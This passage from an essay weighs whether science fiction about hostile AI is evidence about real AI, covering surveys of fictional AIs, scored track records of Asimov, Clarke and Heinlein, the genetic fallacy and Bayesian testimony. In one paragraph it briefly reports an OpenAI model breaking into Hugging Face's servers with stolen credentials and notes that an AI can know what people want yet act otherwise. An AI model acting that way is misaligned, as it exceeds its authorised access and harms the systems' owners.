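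Experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers helped Osawa and colleagues choose 115 fictional AIs, 93 of which first appeared in novels. Two experts scored each AI from 0 to 1 on traits such as friendliness, and the researchers then sorted the AIs into four groups. Average friendliness was 0.84 for human-like AIs, 0.82 for AIs that run infrastructure, 0.58 for simple machines, and 0.56 for "buddies", which are mostly vehicles and other equipment that work alongside people. Weighting these by group size gives an overall average of about 0.73, so the typical AI on this list is fairly friendly.

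An AI's group can be a misleading guide to its friendliness. HAL 9000 is in the buddy group, and Skynet is in the infrastructure group despite that group's high average friendliness. The differences in friendliness between the groups were not statistically significant. The experts also wanted variety, so they took one AI from each work and kept only the original where several were alike. A killer robot and its ten imitations would count once. The list therefore shows the range of AIs that writers have thought of, mainly in Japan and the United States, but shows little about how often they wrote each kind.

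### Films, characters and decisions

Noessel's surveys show most clearly how much the result depends on the unit counted, because he counted much the same body of screen science fiction in three ways. For *Untold AI*, he rated more than a hundred films and series from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive). Sci-fi interfaces reports that the average was slightly negative. The *Transformers* films scored 0 because their good and bad robots balance. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* scored +2 for the android Data, even though he has an evil twin.

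He then tagged each story with one or more lessons an audience might draw from it. The most common of the 35 lessons was that AI will be a useful servant. The lesson that AI will try to subjugate us came third, "AI will be evil" came seventh, and "AI will seek to eliminate humans" came fourteenth, behind the idea that AIs will be regular citizens. Hostility is split among several lessons, which pushes each of them down the list.

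In *Gendered AI* (Sci-fi interfaces, 2019), Noessel counted characters instead, 327 in total. Good, neutral and evil characters were roughly equal in number, with slightly more evil than good. All these ratings are his own judgment, and he calls the goodness scale "wholly subjective".

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sermanet and colleagues | Ethically charged decisions | 21.2% agree with human judgment |
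| Stat Significant | Films, from plot summaries | AI villainous about half the time |
| Oliveira and Yadollahi | Films and franchises with social robots | Sociable robots slightly ahead of violent ones |
| Osawa and colleagues | One AI per work, chosen for variety | Average friendliness about 0.73 out of 1 |
| Sci-fi interfaces | Films and series | Slightly negative on average |
| Sci-fi interfaces | Characters | Roughly even, slightly more evil than good |
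| Sci-fi interfaces | Lessons a story implies | "Useful servants" most common |

These results differ partly because the samples differ, but the choice of what to count could produce equally large differences by itself. If ten films each had one murderous computer and four obliging robots, a hostile machine would appear in 100% of the films, but only 20% of the machines would be hostile. If the computer made three fateful decisions in each film and the robots made one between them, 75% of the fateful decisions would be hostile. All three figures would be correct, so someone could choose one to argue that Hollywood is obsessed with killer AI, or another to argue that it isn't.

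*Terminator 2* is hard to classify because it sends a good machine to fight a bad one. Counting by character makes it half hostile, while counting by film requires calling it hostile, friendly or mixed. Counting by screen time would give another result. Noessel thinks audiences have probably spent far longer watching Data, the *Star Trek* android, try to become human than watching Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, try to destroy humanity. He gave the two works equal weight because timing every scene would have been a full-time job, and his project was a hobby.

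Counts of hostile and friendly machines don't justify discounting a claim because it appears in science fiction, whatever unit is used. In most counts, the hostile and friendly totals are close enough to roughly cancel out. Even if hostile machines were three times as common, that would reflect what writers prefer to write about, which we could already have guessed from their need for conflict.

### Why a share of stories is not a probability

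Stat Significant reports that a model classed roughly half of fictional AIs as villains, and jokes that, according to mainstream entertainment, there is therefore about a 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation. Many of those villains don't seek annihilation, and even an exact count of those that do would describe scripts, not the likely behavior of real AI. Similarly, the share of films about marriage that end in divorce would be a poor estimate of the real divorce rate.

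The figure's steadiness is a reason to doubt that it follows the risk. Over those seventy years computers went from filling rooms to writing essays, and people learned a great deal about what machines can do. If writers were adjusting their villains to the evidence, the share should have changed at some point. Noessel did find that the tone of screen AI has become less negative since the 1920s, but he had very few early films to go on, and *Metropolis* (1927) accounts for much of the early negativity. He also found that the number of AI stories on screen didn't closely follow the "AI winters" of 1974–80 and 1987–93, when research funding collapsed, so audiences were apparently still interested in robots during those years.

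Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to judge the same answers as their human raters. It agreed with the raters 79.4% of the time without special instructions, and up to 95.8% of the time when given a written set of principles. Since these rates are far above 21.2%, the researchers make the reassuring argument that fiction's most common reason for machines going wrong, the misinterpreted instruction, doesn't match modern AI.

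Their comparison shows that the model can tell which choices people approve of, but it was marking written options and had nothing to gain or lose by its answers. An AI can know what people want and do something else. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers would probably have marked "use stolen credentials" as undesirable if somebody had put it in a questionnaire. And had the model done badly on the test, the 21.2% would still have said nothing about it, because that number describes HAL and Skynet. (What people write about AI can affect real models that train on it, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found, but a count of fictional villains doesn't measure that effect.)

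To learn anything about AI from the share of fictional machines that are villains, we would need to know how that share differs between worlds where AI turns out to be safe and worlds where it doesn't. We can observe only one world, and nobody yet knows which kind it is. Older technologies are the nearest substitute, since we already know both the stories and the outcomes for some of them.

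## How often science fiction and its authors have been right

People usually judge science fiction's reliability by collecting its successes, such as mobile phones, submarines and satellites. Discovery UK's *10 Sci-Fi Predictions that Came True* (2025) is one of many lists of these successes. It's entertaining, but it doesn't show how often science fiction is right, because it leaves out the failures.

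### Lists of predictions that came true

Submarines come first on Discovery UK's list, whose introduction mentions Jules Verne. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction*, working submarines had existed since at least the eighteenth century, and Verne published *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* in 1870. The list's introduction also mentions satellites. Arthur C. Clarke did famously propose communications satellites in 1945, but he did so in an article for *Wireless World*, which wasn't a story at all. (Edward Everett Hale had put an artificial satellite in a story in 1869. It was made of brick.)

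The match between a story's prediction and a later invention is also often loose. Pulp writers of the 1930s often wrote about death rays, and a generous reader can now count laser weapons as proof that they were right. SF Encyclopedia calls this "rather a dubious vindication".

People who compile these lists also leave out the failed predictions. The writer who wrote in Scientific American about accidentally anticipating fake news gives some examples: electricity too cheap to meter, robot cooks and maids, and galactic empires with 1950s social arrangements and heroes who still smoke cigarettes.

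Even a list with no mistakes in it would prove little, because there are so many stories to choose from. Wythoff and Leane (2025), in *Time Horizons of Futuristic Fiction*, catalogue 2,559 English-language works set in the future, from novels to video games. If each contained a single guess about technology, with a 1% chance of coming true by luck, we would expect about 26 correct guesses. Most stories contain many guesses, and the catalogue omits works without an entry on Wikipedia or Wikidata, so at that rate luck alone would produce even more.

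A list that also gave the total number of predictions would be better. Kondrashov's *How many of Jules Verne's predictions came true?* reports that experts have counted 108 predictions in Verne's fiction, of which 64 have come true. That rate of 59% would be impressive, but the source is an answer on a quiz page that doesn't identify the experts or explain what they counted as a prediction.

The estimates for science fiction as a whole are even rougher, and neither comes from a count. SF Encyclopedia estimates that for every correct prediction there are a dozen that missed or need some stretching to count as hits, a success rate of about 8%. The writer in Scientific American thinks there have been as many misses as hits.

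### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes the most serious attempt to count failed predictions. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that such arguments deserve little attention because people are bad at predicting the distant future, and Karnofsky tried to check whether that was true.

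He wanted people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for having been right about it. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked them up, and got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then asked the firm Arb Research to score them. Choosing the writers this way was a sensible way to reduce the risk of picking winners, but it may not have removed that risk, since a writer whose ideas had aged very badly might have dropped out of the Big Three.

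*Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech 2022) presents the results. Arb gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction. The researchers searched these for predictions, using software and reading by eye, and dropped any unrelated to technology. Contractors helped them mark each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses). The researchers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient", with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones.

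Karnofsky's totals cover predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. His hit rate excludes ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

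The hit rates depend quite a lot on how the ambiguous cases are counted. If they all count as misses, Asimov's rate falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. If they all count as hits, the rates rise to 56%, 54% and 39%.

Some predictions were strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also expected people to study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. But he predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, too. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

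Arb never used the authors' fiction. The figures therefore measure how accurate three novelists were when they said what they themselves expected to happen. The events in their novels could have come true at a very different rate. Asimov wrote a story, "Everest", on the premise that nobody would ever climb the mountain. According to Big Issue, it came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top. Asimov himself used this example to show that he was no prophet.

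The scores have some bearing on fiction. If these authors had known nothing about where technology was going, their novels could hardly have contained any information about it, except by luck. They seem to have known something, but Arb didn't study how much of that knowledge reached their novels, which also had to meet the demands of a plot.

### Is half right any good?

Karnofsky thinks the record looks "fine". He is impressed by Asimov, finds Clarke solid but harder to judge, and thinks Heinlein was bad. Leech is slightly less positive, saying the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

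Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark. A person can get half their predictions right by being wise, or by predicting things that are about 50% likely anyway. A person can also guarantee one correct prediction by predicting both outcomes. Heinlein wrote in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that the common cold would be conquered. Some of his other correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

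The difficulty ratings should help with this, since a 50% record on surprising claims is much better than a 50% record on obvious ones. But Asimov and Clarke both did better on their difficult predictions than on the rest, although one would expect surprising claims to fail more often, as Heinlein's did. Clarke got 58% of the difficult ones right and about 45% of the others. The samples are small, so this may be chance. It may also be hindsight, because the raters knew what had happened, and it is easier to call a prediction prescient when it came true. The ratings are also unstable. Karnofsky's favourite among Clarke's predictions, that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, dropped from the difficult group to a 3 after he had drafted his article, a change he disagreed with.

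Judging whether a prediction came true is not much easier. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat Arb's assessment of a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Ten predictions were on both lists, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. The first model Spicer tried had found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. Since a hit rate is a share of the predictions counted, it depended here on how finely the reader divided up Asimov's sentences.

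Spicer also mentions that people dispute the value of such scores, and cites the programmer Dan Luu, who has graded futurists himself. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that every one he examined had a poor record. His clearest example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom an admirer had credited with 127 correct or essentially correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu graded the list the admirer cited and put the figure at 7%.

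That gap is too wide to come from a few borderline cases. Karnofsky cites two other reviews of Kurzweil's predictions, which cover different sets and have results in between. About half of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were at least weakly true, but only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019 were.

Luu thinks the poor forecasters relied on one or two big ideas and a shallow knowledge of the subject, while the good ones knew their field in depth and learned from earlier mistakes. He acknowledges that his good forecasters were people he remembered as having been right, which is the kind of selection Karnofsky tried to avoid. Still, his explanation is plausible and would account for some of the pattern in Arb's figures. All three novelists did better when predicting what technology would be able to do than when predicting its effects on the economy or culture. Asimov was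 right 73% of the time about capabilities and 32% about effects, Clarke 51% and 40%, and Heinlein 41% and 19%. The novelists followed science closely but had no comparable expertise in economics.

A sceptic could therefore accept Arb's data and reject the word "fine". But Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't need a precise hit rate. He argues that even if today's AI forecasts are only as good as these casual guesses, they are likely enough to be right to be worth taking seriously. That seems correct for any rate between Heinlein's and Asimov's. It would be harder to defend if strict grading brought all three rates down to 7%.

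### Has anyone scored the stories?

Two recent projects come close to measuring how often science fiction itself has been right. Maibakh's *Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction* describes a database of more than 1,300 technologies from over 100 works published since 1990. Researchers at HSE University in Russia used a language model to extract the technologies from each book, then checked the results by hand. Each technology has a score from 1 (least likely to become real) to 5 (already exists). Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, has the highest average score, 3.94, among authors with at least ten technologies in the database.

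The scores mix what has happened with what somebody thinks could happen, so they are not a track record. A score of 4, for example, is an opinion about feasibility. The researchers also told the model to score each technology using only the text of the book, and a novel from 1994 contains no information about what engineers have built since. They asked for at least five to ten technologies per hundred pages, so the number of "predictions" partly reflects a quota. They also chose recent books to concentrate on predictions that hadn't come true yet. None of this is a serious problem for their purpose, which is to give planners ideas.

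Wythoff and Leane recorded the year each work in their dataset came out and the year in which it is set. A quarter of the works are set within a decade of their release and 58% within fifty years, so many of these futures are already in the past and can be checked. The dataset's "predictions" column contains notes by Wikipedia users on some of the works. One example is that a character in the 1960 film of *The Time Machine* sees a nuclear war begin on 19 August 1966. Nobody has turned the notes into scores, and the volunteers presumably wrote down whatever interested them.

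No usable figure appears to exist for how often what stories depict comes true. To get one, researchers would have to pick stories at random and write down their claims before checking what happened. They would also have to check claims that never appeared in a story, recorded in the same way. People tend to forget this comparison, but without it the result would not show whether fiction is evidence.

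### Most science fiction never happens

If the pessimists are right that only a small fraction of science fiction comes true, "that's science fiction" may seem like a good reason to doubt a claim, since most such claims fail and this one probably will too.

If 95% of the claims in stories turn out false, someone who knows only that a claim comes from a story should give it about a 5% chance of being true. But this doesn't show that the story lowered the claim's chances, because most specific claims about the future are false wherever they come from.

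In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally specific claims about future technology, 200 appear in stories, and 10 of those come true. The other 800 never appear in a story, and 24 of them come true.

| | Come true | Turn out false | Total | Share that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appear in a story | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |
| Don't appear | 24 | 776 | 800 | 3% |
| All claims | 34 | 966 | 1,000 | 3.4% |

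Of the 1,000 claims, 34 are true, so a person should give a claim a 3.4% chance of being true before learning whether it appears in fiction. Stories contain 10 of the 34 true claims (29.4%) and 190 of the 966 false ones (19.7%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Learning that a claim appears in a story should therefore raise the person's credence from 3.4% to 5%, even though 95% of the claims that appear in stories are false.

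With different numbers in the second row, the conclusion could change while the failure rate in fiction stayed the same.

| True claims among the 800 outside fiction | Credence before | Credence after learning the claim is in a story | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (3%) | 3.4% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 40 (5%) | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 56 (7%) | 6.6% | 5% | 0.74 |

Science fiction is wrong 95% of the time in every row of this table. Yet a claim's appearance in science fiction is evidence for the claim in the first row, no evidence either way in the second, and evidence against it in the third. We therefore can't tell which row we are in from the failure rate alone. Nobody has measured the other number, so the ratio of 1.5 is an example rather than an estimate. Even if it were accurate, it would raise a credence of 10% only to about 14%.

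Science fiction's predictions should be compared with equally specific claims. Science fiction writers were right that people would travel to the Moon, at a time when respectable scientists regularly argued that it was impossible. They were mostly wrong about how it would happen. In Heinlein's *Rocket Ship Galileo* (1947), teenage boys do much of the work of building the ship, in a backyard. Many writers had private companies pay for the voyage, and many didn't foresee that people on Earth would watch the landing on television. If we compared the whole plot of *Rocket Ship Galileo* with an engineer's bare statement that people would one day reach the Moon, the engineer would seem far more accurate because he said less. A fair comparison would be with an engineer who had also predicted who would build the ship, who would pay for it and where it would launch.

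The closest thing to such a comparison comes from professional forecasting. In 2002 a reviewer judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a respected work by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Karnofsky notes that people often get 40% to 50% of interesting predictions right. Asimov and Clarke are in that range, so being novelists doesn't seem to have made them worse forecasters than the professionals. But nobody matched the novelists' and professionals' predictions for specificity, and both sets are nonfiction.

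### Where the hits come from

SF Encyclopedia writes that when a story turns out to be right, "the explanation is not magic, just good research". Verne took advice from friends who were engineers. Nevil Shute had spent years as an aeronautical engineer before he wrote *No Highway* (1948), in which metal fatigue endangers aircraft. Several planes crashed because of metal fatigue soon afterwards.

The most famous case is Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published in March 1944. It outlined an atomic bomb. The United States was secretly building one at the time, and a federal agent soon visited the magazine's offices.

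Cartmill didn't need a leak, though it's easy to see why somebody suspected one. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and stories about atomic weapons were commonplace by the 1920s. In 1939 physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, and anyone could read about it. Heinlein published atomic stories in 1940 and 1941, and Lester del Rey followed in 1942. According to SF Encyclopedia, such stories became much more accurate in the early 1940s. That timing suggests that writers were drawing on the new physics rather than on foresight.

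"Deadline" was therefore some evidence that a bomb was possible. If physicists had found that uranium atoms don't split, Cartmill would have been less likely to write the story, or would at least have made it vaguer. The discovery of fission led to both the story and the bomb. But a reader in 1944 would have had trouble using this evidence. The same magazines were full of death rays, and readers needed to know some physics to tell which weapon had science behind it. Those who knew the physics had little need for the story as evidence.

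Some hits have no such explanation. In Robert Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* (1895), a mad scientist declares that a grain of matter (about 65 milligrams) contains enough energy to lift a hundred thousand tons nearly two miles. Lifting that weight two miles takes about 3.2 trillion joules, and Einstein's equation E = mc², published ten years later, gives about 5.8 trillion for a grain. Cromie was within a factor of two, a year before anyone discovered radioactivity. This was probably luck. The claim would look impressive on a list of correct predictions, but a reader in 1895 had no reason to believe it.

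Writers also missed developments that were going on around them. Early science fiction authors were so taken with the dramatic possibilities of robots that they hardly noticed computers, and they missed the transistor entirely. They caught up once computers were becoming common. Frederik Pohl was an exception. In 1965 he imagined a portable device that served as a telephone, credit card, alarm clock, reference library and secretary. But in general, writers seem to have picked up on published science only when they saw a story in it.

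### Searching for aliens in the pulps

If writers' successes come from research, their guesses should be worthless where there was nothing to research. Stanway, an astronomer at the University of Warwick, tested this idea in a joke paper, *Where to Search For Life* (2026). The paper proposes that, since science fiction is so good at predicting things, astronomers should look for alien life in the constellations that science fiction magazines mention most. According to its first page, the invented journal *April Unum* received, accepted, published and retracted it on 1 April.

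Elizabeth Stanway's study was a joke, but she took some care with the method. She searched online archives of eight magazines, including *Astounding*, *Amazing Stories* and *Galaxy*, for the names of 54 constellations. She counted each issue in which a name appeared and removed duplicates. She also searched for the genitive, the form used in star names, such as "Ceti" for Cetus. She left out the names Cancer, Crater, Hercules and Leo because most results had nothing to do with the sky. She didn't separate stories from advertisements or factual articles.

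Andromeda had the most mentions, with 572, followed by Orion with 496. Among the genitives, Ceti led with 201, followed by Eridani with 154. Stanway found that the magazines largely agreed with one another and takes this as a sign of reliability, but writers would also agree if they had all heard of the same constellations. She then compared the mentions with a rough model of where in the galaxy habitable planets should be common, and the overlap was "not striking".

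For readers who aren't convinced, she suggests that the aliens may be hiding and have the mental powers to stop humans from thinking about their home. In that case, astronomers should search the constellations that writers mention least, such as Lacerta and Scutum. Together, the two arguments treat both a constellation's popularity and its obscurity as evidence of aliens. The witch-hunters Spee described reasoned the same way when they took a woman's guilt as proven whether or not she fled.

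In a serious appendix to her joke paper, Stanway explains where the inference fails. She writes that science fiction has earned its reputation for prediction by extrapolating logically from existing knowledge. Writers from the 1930s to the 1960s could build on the rocket and nuclear research of their day, and the steady growth of communications suggested something like the smartphone. They had no similar basis for predicting where aliens might live. Nobody had yet imagined whole classes of planets that astronomers now know about, and even the best-read author could have picked the right place only by chance.

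Constellations are also a poor way to say where aliens live, because the stars in one only look close together from Earth and may be at very different distances. A careful writer would have named a particular star, but most writers cared more about what the aliens were like than about where they lived, and used the names to make a story sound scientific.

Most of the references to Ceti in her data are to Tau Ceti, which writers favoured because it is the nearest stable, single star like the Sun, only 12 light years away. Astronomers have since reported at least four planets there. Writers also relied on research when they chose 61 Cygni, which became popular after an astronomer in 1942 interpreted variations in its motion as a possible sign of a giant planet. Later measurements ruled that interpretation out, and nobody has confirmed a planet there since.

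## When a belief came from a story: the genetic fallacy and its limits

A boy who read science fiction magazines in the 1940s might have grown up believing that both Tau Ceti and 61 Cygni have planets. Only the belief about Tau Ceti has held up. Both beliefs came from the same magazines, so we can't tell from their origin alone which is true.

People who say "you only think that because you've seen *The Terminator*" are also talking about a belief's origin. They may be right about the origin, but whether it is a reason to doubt the belief depends on what other reasons the believer has for holding it and how the film produced it.

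### Finding an idea and justifying it

The "genetic" in "genetic fallacy" refers to genesis, not genes. Klement (2002) writes in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s, and that philosophers first used it for a narrow mistake about science, confusing a theory's history with its logical structure. He cites a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. A theory's history includes who thought of it and what gave them the idea. Its logical structure is what the theory claims and what would count for or against it.

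Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction in a 1938 book. The context of discovery is how someone came to think of an idea, and the context of justification is the reasons for accepting it. Ward (2010) writes in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that philosophers have widely accepted the importance of this distinction ever since, and that they traditionally call it a genetic fallacy to conflate the two.

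Sober's *Philosophy of Biology* retells the usual example, in which the chemist August Kekulé was trying to work out the structure of benzene. While gazing at a fire, he hallucinated two whirling snakes that grabbed each other's tails and formed a circle, which gave him the idea that benzene is a ring. Visions are a poor way to find out how molecules are built, but Kekulé could then test the idea with experiments, and benzene does turn out to be a ring. If a historian discovered that he had made up the snakes, chemists would still have just as much evidence for the ring structure.

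James Cameron's idea may have come from a fever dream, an origin similar to that of Kekulé's idea. But Kekulé then tested his idea, while Cameron made a film of his.

An origin can also be disreputable without being unreliable. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, as the philosopher Boudry recounts, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the hazards of tobacco. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry reminded people of this history. Hitler's character has no bearing on what smoke does to lungs. A fairer question is whether scientists with such a patron would have dared to report that smoking was harmless, since that concerns whether their findings depended on the facts. Researchers in other countries have since answered it by getting the same result.

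People can also commit the genetic fallacy by accepting a belief because of its origin. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. It would be a mistake to conclude that her position is wrong. If adopting it had lost her campaign donations instead, people might admire her courage, but it would be equally mistaken to conclude that she was right. Some logic textbooks count only the first mistake as the genetic fallacy. Klement finds this strange because their reason, that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its merits, applies to both.

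### Drawing a belief from an urn

Elliott Sober thinks philosophers have drawn too strong a conclusion from the Kekulé story. He agrees that nobody can *deduce* whether a belief is true from how someone came to hold it. But most reasoning isn't deduction, and he sees no reason to deny that a belief's origin can make it more or less probable.

Sober imagines walking into his introductory philosophy class with an urn that contains a hundred slips of paper, each with a different number on it. He draws the slip marked 78 and announces that exactly 78 people are present. His colleague Rebos carefully counts the people in her own class and gets 104. We can say that Sober is probably wrong and Rebos is probably right without looking round either room, just from knowing how they formed their beliefs. Sober's draw had nothing to do with how many people were there, whereas Rebos would have reached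 a different number if a different number of people had turned up.

Klement seems to disagree. He says that when we learn a belief came from a random process, we may conclude the believer isn't justified, but we have no evidence that the belief is false. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time.

Both of them can be right, because they are making different comparisons. If every attendance from 1 to 100 was equally likely, the chance that exactly 78 people were present was 1% before Sober drew the slip, and it is still 1% afterwards. His belief is implausible because any exact number would have been. If the slip had read "more than five people are here", he would have formed his belief just as randomly, but it would have had a 95% chance of being true.

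A belief formed by drawing a slip from an urn deserves the credence it would have deserved if nobody had drawn the slip. The same is true of beliefs that come from films, if the films carry no information. Someone who took the whole plot of *The Terminator* as a forecast is almost certainly wrong, because the plot is very specific, like an exact number such as 78 drawn from the urn. Someone who took from it only that machines might escape human control has a much vaguer belief, which is more likely to be right.

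A belief's origin can be evidence against it, but a random origin is not enough. Klement describes an elaborate set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it. Someone looking at the mirrors believes that the cat is on the mat *because* it is somewhere else. He also mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. If the parents are usually right, a belief formed this way is probably wrong. Klement thinks that such cases are rare. Films would be one only if they led people to believe a broad claim such as "machines might escape human control" more readily when it is false than when it is true.

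### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unsupported because whatever caused it was insensitive to the truth. It can therefore succeed even if the belief is true.

Many causes of a belief do nothing to discredit it. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with his belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy. He believes this because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. His memory partly causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. To debunk a belief by pointing to its cause, a critic has to find a cause that isn't also a reason for the belief.

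Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a harder case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true just because of what its words mean.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to suspect that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since that is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

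Influences of this kind are so common that if each one undermined the belief it affected, hardly anyone would be entitled to believe anything. Vavova therefore looks for a way to tell the harmful ones from the rest. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help elderly patients. The data persuade you that they do, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half of the subjects saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data. The experimenters can't tell you which half you were in.

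You should now be less confident that pets help. You can't argue that you must have been in the lucky half because you believe pets help and they do, since that relies on the belief in doubt. It is merely possible that the experimenters were also exposed to hidden cues at some time, but you have evidence of a 50% chance that you were. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means the reason doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

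Vavova considers and rejects a stricter rule, under which people would have to revise a belief unless they had independent reason to think they weren't mistaken. White is suspicious of such demands because they lead to a very general scepticism. For example, nobody can prove that their whole life isn't a simulation without relying on something they already believe. Vavova avoids this problem by requiring revision only when there is positive evidence of error.

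White and Vavova disagree about what troubles Cohen. White thinks it is disagreement, since Cohen had really discovered that clever people at Harvard thought otherwise. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same belief, no one would disagree, but there would still be reason to doubt the belief. Her answer seems right, and it applies to films. If everyone had seen and believed the same film, the lack of dissenters wouldn't be reassuring.

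Suppose someone realises that they believe in a machine takeover partly because of a film they saw at the age of twelve. Under Vavova's rule, they need to revise the belief only if they have reason to think that the film probably misled them, not just that it might have. They would have such a reason if they searched their memory, found no other grounds for the belief, and saw that the film would have convinced them whatever was true of computers. They couldn't dismiss that reason by saying that machines are dangerous and that they were lucky to have seen the film.

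An origin therefore undermines a belief when the believer has no other support for it and the process would have produced it whether or not it was true. Both conditions are necessary. Kekulé would have seen his snakes whatever the shape of benzene, but he soon had experiments to rely on. Rebos has only her count to support her figure, but the result of a count depends on how many people are there. The case of a believer who has arguments as well as a film needs separate treatment.

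Many real cases fall short of this condition because people can't reconstruct how they came to believe something. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses what he calls gray cases, in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that learning about the influence can still give a person a practical reason to act. For example, someone who suspects that a film has shaped their view of AI could read about AI.

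Klement describes one more situation in which it is fair to bring up a belief's origin. People sometimes treat the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. They might argue, for example, that so many people fear intelligent machines that there must be some real danger. This assumes that the best explanation of the fear is a real danger that people have somehow noticed. A critic can answer that they have all seen the same films, which explains the fear at least as well. The critic is entitled to propose a different origin, without committing the genetic fallacy, because the argument already relied on a claim about where the belief came from. If the critic is right, the argument fails, and the danger is as likely as it was before anyone made the argument.

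### How much to discount a witness

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that most of what we believe comes from the word of others. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. We can check a known liar's proof without considering their dishonesty, but it matters a great deal when they ask us to take their word for something. How a person came to make a claim matters in the same way when their word is all we have.

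Suppose a woman who works in computing tells a friend that a new kind of system is dangerous. There is a 60% chance that she would say this if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, so her statement has a likelihood ratio of 6. The friend's prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%.

The friend then learns that she loves a film about exactly this danger. The film would, independently of anything she knows, cause her to make the claim one time in three, whether or not it is true. She now has two ways of coming to say it. If the claim is true, there is a 0.6 chance that she says it because of what she knows, and in a third of the remaining cases she says it because of the film:

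*0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.73*

If the claim is false, the chance is

*0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.40*

The likelihood ratio has dropped from 6 to about 1.83, and the friend's credence should be about 17%.

It may be easier to see with whole numbers. Out of 3,000 claims like this one, 300 are true.

| | True claims she asserts | False claims she asserts | Share of her assertions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
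| Without the film | 180 | 270 | 40% |
| With the film | 220 | 1,080 | 17% |

The film lowers the friend's credence so much because there were many more false claims than true ones for it to act on. It adds 40 true assertions to her 180 and 810 false ones to her 270. Even a film that worked on her only one time in ten would lower the friend's credence from 40% to about 27%.

But no amount of influence of this kind can bring it below 10%. If the film *always* caused her to make the claim, she would assert all 300 true claims and all 2,700 false ones, and her word would leave the friend at the prior. To see this in general, let *a* be the chance that she would make the claim without the film if it is true, *b* the chance if it is false, and *f* the chance that the film causes her to make it. The likelihood ratio is

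*(a + (1 − a)f) / (b + (1 − b)f)*

and the top of this fraction minus the bottom is *(a − b)(1 − f)*. This can't be negative if she is at all more likely to make the claim when it is true, so the ratio is never below 1.

A listener who learns about the film should therefore give up some or all of the credence that the speaker's testimony added, but no more than that, because weak testimony for a claim is not evidence against it. Bostrom's correction for good-story bias works the same way.

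The result depends on the film being equally likely to convince her whether the claim is true or false. If it convinced her a third of the time when the claim was true, it would have to convince her more than 70% of the time when the claim was false before her testimony counted against the claim. People who know about a real danger may conceivably be less impressed by films about it, but we would need some evidence to believe the difference is that large.

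Because the film can only prompt her to speak, her silence is as informative as it would have been without the film. If she has seen it and still doesn't call the system dangerous, the friend's credence should drop from 10% to about 4.7%.

### When the witnesses have all seen the same film

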